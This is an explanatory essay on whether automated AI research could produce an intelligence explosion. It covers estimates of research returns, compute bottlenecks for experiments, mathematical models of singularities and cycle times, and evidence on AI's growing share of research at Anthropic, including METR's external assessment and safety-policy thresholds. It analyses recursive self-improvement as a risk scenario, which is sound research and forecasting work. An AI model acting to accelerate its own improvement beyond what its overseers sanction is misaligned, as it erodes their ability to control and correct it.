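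Moore's law shows why these results, which skeptics often cite, aren't decisive evidence against an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count (*r* was about 5), even though each researcher achieved a much smaller percentage gain than before. Growth didn't become explosive because people did the research, and their number didn't double whenever the transistor count did.

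For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of about a third. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with values of *r* far above 1 and far below it. It shows that *β* is greater than zero, which the model already assumes.

The figure of 5 for chips is also too high for a loop that runs on software alone. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that *r* is lower if only the labor grows, as happens when a lab adds AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips.

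### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate *r* for AI by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden did it for computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers in each. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) drew on evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort.

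All of these leave open how much less computing power it now takes to run a model of a given ability, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore gives the most weight to the computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. On Tadepalli's figures, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so *r* is barely above 1.

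| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

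Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it.

Chan and colleagues apply Ho and Whitfill's averages, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, to a case where machines do all the research and nothing else limits progress. This makes *p* 1.39, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

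The *λ* of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas in the standard model researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 1, *β* would be about 0.72 and *p* about 1.28, and the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 than on the value of *λ*.

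Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates could be wrong. The most worrying is that computing power grew enormously during the years the data cover, so some apparent improvements in software may have worked only because the computers were bigger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of basic training grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples every year, those rates give an *r* of 0.83 and 0.37. A lab whose computing power stopped growing might have an *r* closer to the lower figure.

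Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after basic training, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for agents, which have recently mattered a great deal. Counting paper authors could bias the result either way, since some authors do little research on the subject and some important contributors work in other fields.

Applying the model to an intelligence explosion also requires a long extrapolation. In the model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a lab has a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but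 possibly a later one.

Based on the published numbers, *r* looks somewhat more likely than not to be above 1. But the growth in computing power is a good reason to be less confident in that conclusion, and nobody has yet measured *r* with computing power held constant.

### Tasks that machines can't do

The standard model treats a large number of weak researchers as a perfect substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

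In Tadepalli's own model, AI research consists of many tasks, and an explosion needs progress in both *efficiency*, which increases the number of AI workers, and *capability*, which is the share of tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research, much as in Amdahl's law. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workers over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1 for an explosion.

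The table's figure of 1.07 is the returns for efficiency. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and how long people took on METR's tasks. Because long tasks are rare in that collection, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. This gives an estimate of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. So making AI researchers cheap enough may be harder than making them able to do the work.

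Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli says this is not a 49 percent probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect where the published estimates lie. The growth rate of efficiency accounted for nearly half of the uncertainty.

The capability estimate is less reliable than the efficiency estimate because it treats the time a task takes an expert as a measure of its difficulty. An expert may need only ten minutes to choose which research direction to back, but that may still be the last task a machine learns to do well.

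### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments, and the experiments use most of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent a tenth of its research computing on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. If a software breakthrough doubled the number of AI researchers, they would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

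How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labor and experimental computing power count equally today, and labor then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output afterward (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
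| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

Below 1, output has a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI labs. Labor easily replaces computing power in the simpler version of their model, but hardly replaces it at all in the version that allows for the growing size of the best AI models.

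The second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Suppose a lab uses nine times as much computing power for experiments as for its final training run, and an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent as much as that run. The lab can then run at most 900 informative experiments. If better algorithms make all training ten times more efficient, the lab will use the same computing power to train a much more capable model, and an informative experiment will still need at least 1 percent of the computing power of the final run. The limit stays at 900 however many AI researchers the lab has.

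Eth and Davidson expect workarounds, partly because more efficient algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past. As the example shows, that helps only if small experiments remain informative. They sometimes do. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and think a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion.

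AI researchers could also choose their experiments better, but the gain is limited. If one experiment in five currently leads to an improvement, perfect judgment would yield at most five times as many improvements from the same computers. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports a similar ceiling in simulations, where an agent that nearly always picked the best available hypothesis finished at most 8.9 times faster than one that usually picked at random.

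Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. Until labs publish estimates like these, the need for computing power to run experiments seems the best single reason to doubt that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

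David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence.

One objection is that very few things accelerate for long, so anyone who predicts it for intelligence needs unusually good evidence. The best reply is that something similar has happened before. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over most of the last million years, the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as more people had more ideas and the ideas supported more people. But that acceleration took a very long time and then stopped. The precedent makes an accelerating loop less extraordinary, but it doesn't make one likely for intelligence.

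Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, relying on Bloom and colleagues. The *r* of 5 for Moore's law is enough to answer the general form of this objection, but not the more specific objection that *r* for AI software may be close to 1 today and fall as researchers use up the easy ideas.

One slow input to research can also hold back the rest, creating a bottleneck. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. This holds in their model, but nobody knows which tasks will resist automation, so it shows only that Thorstad's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow.

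Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors can't shrink forever, and computers need energy. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 for reasons like this, so the question is how much progress comes first. Some parts of the software have little room left. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Overall, though, the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled more than nine times in seven years, and there is no obvious sign that these gains are about to end.

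Thorstad's final reason is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess, Go and weather forecasting. One reply is that whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with chess ratings. A better reply is to measure how much each additional point of performance speeds up research. If each point speeds up research by a fixed percentage, linear gains in performance can still sustain exponential growth.

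### Naam and the strength of the present loop

Cunningham and colleagues attempt roughly this measurement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, or roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

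The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained about 16 points. That is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the loop would have at most a little over half the strength it needs.

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but argues that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate is plausible for the present. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

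The best reply is that people still do much of the research, and the loop gets stronger as machines take over. Cunningham and colleagues' model, which gives a rough idea of the increase, treats the loop's strength as proportional to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. It also equates one point on the index with having about 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI model. At the upper end of that range, the loop would sustain itself once AI researchers took up about half of the spending. At the lower end, it would fall just short even if they took up all of it. So full automation could still lead to an explosion despite Naam's factor of 5 to 10, but it wouldn't guarantee one.

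Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far. METR's time horizons are the obvious counterexample, since they doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on. Naam doubts that such tests reflect real research, which is harder. Also, according to an estimate that Tadepalli uses, more computing power explains about half of the growth in time horizons, so the trend can speed up without any self-improvement.

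Naam also argues that just keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and may soon take better AI as well. Exponentially growing needs don't by themselves stop a self-improvement loop, because a loop with an *r* above 1 supplies exponentially growing labor. But the point about the present pace is a good one, because staff at the leading labs have more than doubled every year, which can't go on for long. When it stops, AI will first have to make up for the missing recruits, and progress will speed up only if AI contributes more than that.

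### Loops that reach beyond one lab's software

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that if organizations share their improvements, research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organization is. For example, suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.7 more at the same lab and, if shared, 0.4 more at other labs. The chain dies out if the labs keep everything secret, but it keeps growing if they share, because each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total.

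AI could also help improve and produce chips, so computing power would not stay fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, but the high *r* for Moore's law supports the estimate for chip technology.

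Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors is enough for growth to become infinite within six years. The infinity is not a literal prediction, but the simulation does show that several loops together can sustain explosive growth even when none of them could do so alone.

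Adding chips relieves the shortage of computing power for experiments, but slowly. A lab can use better software almost immediately, while a new chip must be designed and manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build.

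## Cycle time: when accelerating growth becomes a mathematical singularity

In the standard model of automated research, every gain in software efficiency speeds up research immediately, which is partly why efficiency in the model reaches infinity on a definite date whenever *r* is above 1. Whether such an infinity is possible depends on the generation time, which is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes.

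### Doublings that each take half as long

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and at some point they take over the work of designing their successors. The next doubling still takes two years. After that the designers think twice as fast, so another doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and so on. The times add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

so by the end of year 4 there have been infinitely many doublings and computers are infinitely fast.

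This series is a simplified retelling of an older model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the original, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists that spends money on artificial colleagues. Let *c* be the size of the community and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending. Then

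d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *kc*.

Researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more machine researchers. Solomonoff set *k* to 0.173, which halves the price of computing every four years if the research community doesn't grow.

For any positive *R*, the community's size becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes 4.6 years if a year's spending could buy a second community of the same size at the starting price, 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

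Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of the middle case.

### How weak the feedback can be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how weak the feedback between knowledge and computer speed could be and still produce a singularity. In his first model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. Knowledge then becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought this model was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he let speed grow only as the square of knowledge. To his surprise, this model also reached infinity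 in a finite time. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, the singularity disappeared and growth was exponential.

A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), looks more closely at the border between exponential growth and a singularity. If *x* starts at 1 and d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1 + 1/*n*), then *x* becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity at *t* = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at *t* = 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, and disappears only when the exponent equals 1.

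This makes any predicted date very sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a spread of values for *r* based on a published estimate, which gives a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the mathematical singularity is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is infinite because values of *r* only slightly above 1 put the date so far off.

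Moravec also found a growth law that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The table compares it with two other laws, all three starting from 1.

| Growth law | Level at *t* = 1 | Level at *t* = 5 | Level at *t* = 9 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* | 2.7 | 148 | 8,100 | Never |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + ln *x*) | 5.6 | 10⁶⁴ | about 10³⁵¹⁹ | Never |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*^1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ | *t* = 10 |

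The middle law gives a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. If *t* is in years, this curve stays above the one that reaches infinity until a tiny fraction of a second before *t* = 10. A curve that never reaches infinity can therefore be far higher, for nearly the whole period, than one that does.

Ray Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought it was already visible in the long-run data and found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world." In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, which he says would look infinite to us for all practical purposes.

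There is a general test for which growth laws reach infinity. If a system at level *A* improves at the rate *f*(*A*), gaining a small amount d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ takes

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so the system reaches infinity after one year. The system never reaches infinity if *f*(*A*) is *A* ln *A*, because the integral is then infinite. Ord thinks the second law could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. But among smooth growth laws, the range that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity is very narrow, and any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it.

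### Why improvement in steps changes the result

In a smooth equation, a gain feeds back the instant it occurs, but real feedback has a delay. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 meters away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to notice, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but an AI lab's steps can last for months.

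Suppose an AI system at level *A* takes a year to build its successor, whose level is *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, the levels in successive years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive, but if AI instead improves continuously at the rate *A*² per year, its level reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

With yearly steps, no rule for the size of the gains can produce an infinity, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The steps would have to get shorter. Let *Tₙ* be the time that cycle *n* takes and Δ*Aₙ* the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

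Σ*Tₙ* is finite and ΣΔ*Aₙ* = ∞.

For growth to become a mathematical singularity, infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time, and the total gain must grow without limit. Ord names the time requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many stages of a race.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never exceeds that total plus the starting level. If the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, every cycle finishes by the date Σ*Tₙ*, and capability passes every finite level before then.

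Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years and each cycle multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then almost 10⁶²⁰, all within 25 months. It never becomes infinite at any finite date, because the cycle times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no finite total. Now suppose cycle *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. These cycle times have a finite total, and capability becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. But by year 100 it has risen by only about 516, so practically all the growth happens in the last seven months, in cycles far too short for any machine to carry out. The first system is therefore more worrying than the second, even though it has no singularity.

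Rising growth rates are also poor evidence that capability will become infinite in finite time. If the continuously compounded monthly growth rate started at zero and rose steadily by 10 percentage points each month, capability would grow as e^(0.05*t²), with *t* in months. It would increase about three-trillionfold in two years but remain finite on every later date. No finite record of growth can establish whether the theorem's conditions hold, since both depend on later cycles.

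### A floor under the cycle time

The series of doublings that ends in year 4 meets both conditions mathematically, but its ninetieth doubling would have to take less time than light takes to cross an atom. If no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months.

| Year | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
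|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 10 | – | 537 million |

From year 3.75 on, speed grows 16-fold every year. That is extraordinarily fast, but it is plain exponential growth and has no singularity.

Any nonzero floor on cycle time keeps speed finite, but the floor's length greatly affects how fast speed grows. With a one-year floor, speed would double each year. With a one-month floor, it would eventually grow 4,096-fold a year, and with a one-week floor, about 4.5 quadrillion-fold.

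A floor doesn't always reduce growth to an exponential, either. The example assumes that every cycle brings exactly one doubling, but a larger AI workforce might achieve more in each cycle. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the standard model, so that a discovery helps with research only after the lab has deployed it. The systems already deployed determine the size of the workforce during each delay period, so capability can rise only by a finite amount in that period, and the infinity disappears for every value of *r*. But with *r* at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the *logarithm* of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had become a million times as efficient would be a trillion times as efficient a little over six months later.

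There is presumably some minimum cycle time. Ord points out that the loops that could improve AI have very different lengths. Developing a successor to the machines that now print the finest chips might take decades, and developing a better way of training models might take months. An agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the very short loops change only a small part of the system, so they should soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops produce a better model.

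The floor is much harder to estimate. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. Today's engineers can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join the team, because somebody has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. But engineers with much better tools, including better robots, might rebuild the factory far more quickly. The same could be true of training runs, so three months might be a reasonable floor for one generation of AI but far too long for the next.

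Ord suggests that governments could require the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. This seems sensible, because a falling generation time would be an early sign of acceleration, and labs already know how long their training runs take.

### Ceilings and phases

Growth can also stop because capability has a ceiling. The highest ceiling Ord considers is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. The resources of one solar system may impose a lower ceiling, since spreading to other stars is slow. Below that, progress might stop at the best possible silicon chip or the best possible neural network, if nobody finds a replacement. It might also stop for lack of training data in some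 fields, or because the AI that started the process wasn't good enough to take it further.

An intelligence explosion would produce something close to omniscient or perfectly rational only if it reached the highest ceiling. People who discuss such explosions sometimes assume this outcome without that condition. Two explosions could also end at different levels, for example if only one produced a better kind of chip.

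Ord thinks a likely course for an explosion has four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human rate.
2. Machines take over more of the work and shorten the cycles, so growth accelerates.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential, and it may account for little of the total gain. In the example with the three-month floor, suppose computers can become at most about a million times as fast as they were at the start, which takes twenty doublings. The accelerating phase lasts 3.75 years and multiplies their speed by 16. The steady phase then takes four years and multiplies it by another 65,536. (A real ceiling would slow growth somewhat before computers reached it.) So if growth stopped accelerating,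 that wouldn't mean the explosion was nearly over.

### An infinity that depends on the measure

All of this treats capability as a number. As with chess ratings, whether capability grows faster than exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

If a quantity grows past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about which of the two better measures intelligence should therefore still agree about whether there is a singularity, and when.

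But this doesn't hold if one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose an AI fails 10 out of 100 tasks on a test, and the number of failures falls by one a month.

| Month | Failures per 100 tasks | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The number of tasks per failure follows the same kind of curve as von Foerster's population forecast and becomes infinite in month 10, when the AI gets everything right. The measure is valid, and engineers often use a similar one, the mean time between failures, but an infinite value means only that the AI made no mistakes on the test.

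Physicists have met the same problem. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. The description also contains an infinity at the center, which no change of coordinates removes.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of computer work in METR's collection, at any length, with perfect reliability. The model might still be bad at learning from experience or having new ideas. Software efficiency has a related weakness, because an AI with unlimited computing power might still do poorly in fields where nobody can check the answers well enough to train it.

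### Fast enough without an infinity

Researchers who use these models generally don't expect a real infinity, so the theorem rules out very little that anybody expected. It also doesn't bear on whether *r* is above 1. According to Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that is a separate judgment. He gave it in an interview recorded in July 2026, before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

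Vinge's singularity requires change to outpace human understanding, which a finite speedup could achieve. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. People would have about a tenth as long to make each new system safe or write laws for it.

To illustrate his hundredfold increase, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, airplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. They had actually arrived over the century before 1985, and any one of them might take a person years to understand.

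## What the use of AI in AI research shows so far

Solomonoff's artificial colleagues were hypothetical, but AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them. Their record is the most direct evidence available about the self-improvement loop. This evidence is easy to misread because AI would speed up progress both as a useful research assistant and in the early part of an intelligence explosion.

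A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace of progress, whereas a tool that only assists researchers would raise it once. Suppose a lab's models gain 15 points a year on some test, and a new AI tool raises that to 20. If the tool is only an assistant, the lab will go on gaining about 20 points a year. In a self-sustaining loop, the extra gains would improve the tool enough to raise the pace again, to 27 points a year and then 36, even if the lab hired nobody and bought no chips. Evidence for such a loop therefore has to show the pace rising repeatedly, not just once by a large amount, and by more than growth in staff and computing power explains.

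Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. A loop can be strong at one stage and fail at another. Most published figures are about the first stage, the labor that models supply.

### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues, who estimated that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, published their paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy on September 28, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the Chan paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

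The paper cites two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The code figure measures volume. If people at a company keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80 percent even though nobody's work has changed. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI wrote over 80 percent of that, its code alone came to more than six times the former total, so most of AI's code was extra rather than a replacement for what people used to write.

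It is harder to say how much research all this code produces. Kwa argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. But if half of the new code is padding, output rises to only about 1.6 times its earlier level. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

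The 26 percent figure is more relevant to the loop because it measures finished work rather than lines of code, but it still depends on how one weights the tasks. An AI that completes 26 of a lab's 100 tasks might save only 5 percent of the lab's working hours if those tasks are the short ones. Even if the figure means 26 percent of the hours and AI does that work instantly, by Amdahl's law the lab becomes only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

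The growth from 1 to 26 percent in five months is more impressive than the 26 percent itself, but two data points can support very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in about November 2027. But such shares often follow an S-curve, and over these five months the ratio of AI's share to the remaining share doubled about once a month. If that continued, AI would do 90 percent of the work by January 2027. The remaining work might be much harder to automate, in which case both forecasts are too early.

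There is some evidence that completing assigned tasks is different from producing research that experts in the subject would accept. In "shadow evaluations" of Claude Opus 4.8, the model attempted two papers that researchers hadn't yet published, and those researchers rejected its attempts. But two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, are considerably more capable.

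### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A lab could hand a lot of work to AI and still not progress any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR carried out the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

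Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR said neither 1.3 times nor three times the old pace would have been surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

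METR also used evidence other than the index, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers depending heavily on METR's judgment.

That judgment matters most in determining what caused the speedup. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. That figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

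The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. But METR also understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life" there. So the acceleration METR measured comes mainly from people working with AI, which is compatible with both a feedback loop that is gaining strength and a very good set of tools.

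Public models are also getting better at work relevant to AI R&D, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### What a doubling implies

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company says it "may imminently" do so.

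In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Whether they had matters for the company's promises, but much less for the intelligence explosion, because nothing special happens to a feedback loop when progress reaches twice its old pace.

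Cotra's more interesting argument is that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and the total growth rate doubles while training compute keeps growing as before, software's contribution must triple, from half of the old total to one and a half times it. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, its contribution must increase 2.5-fold.

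Researchers also need experiments to improve software. If labor and computing power for experiments count equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output on the same chips takes nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a labor gain of about tenfold after allowing for this and for the uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

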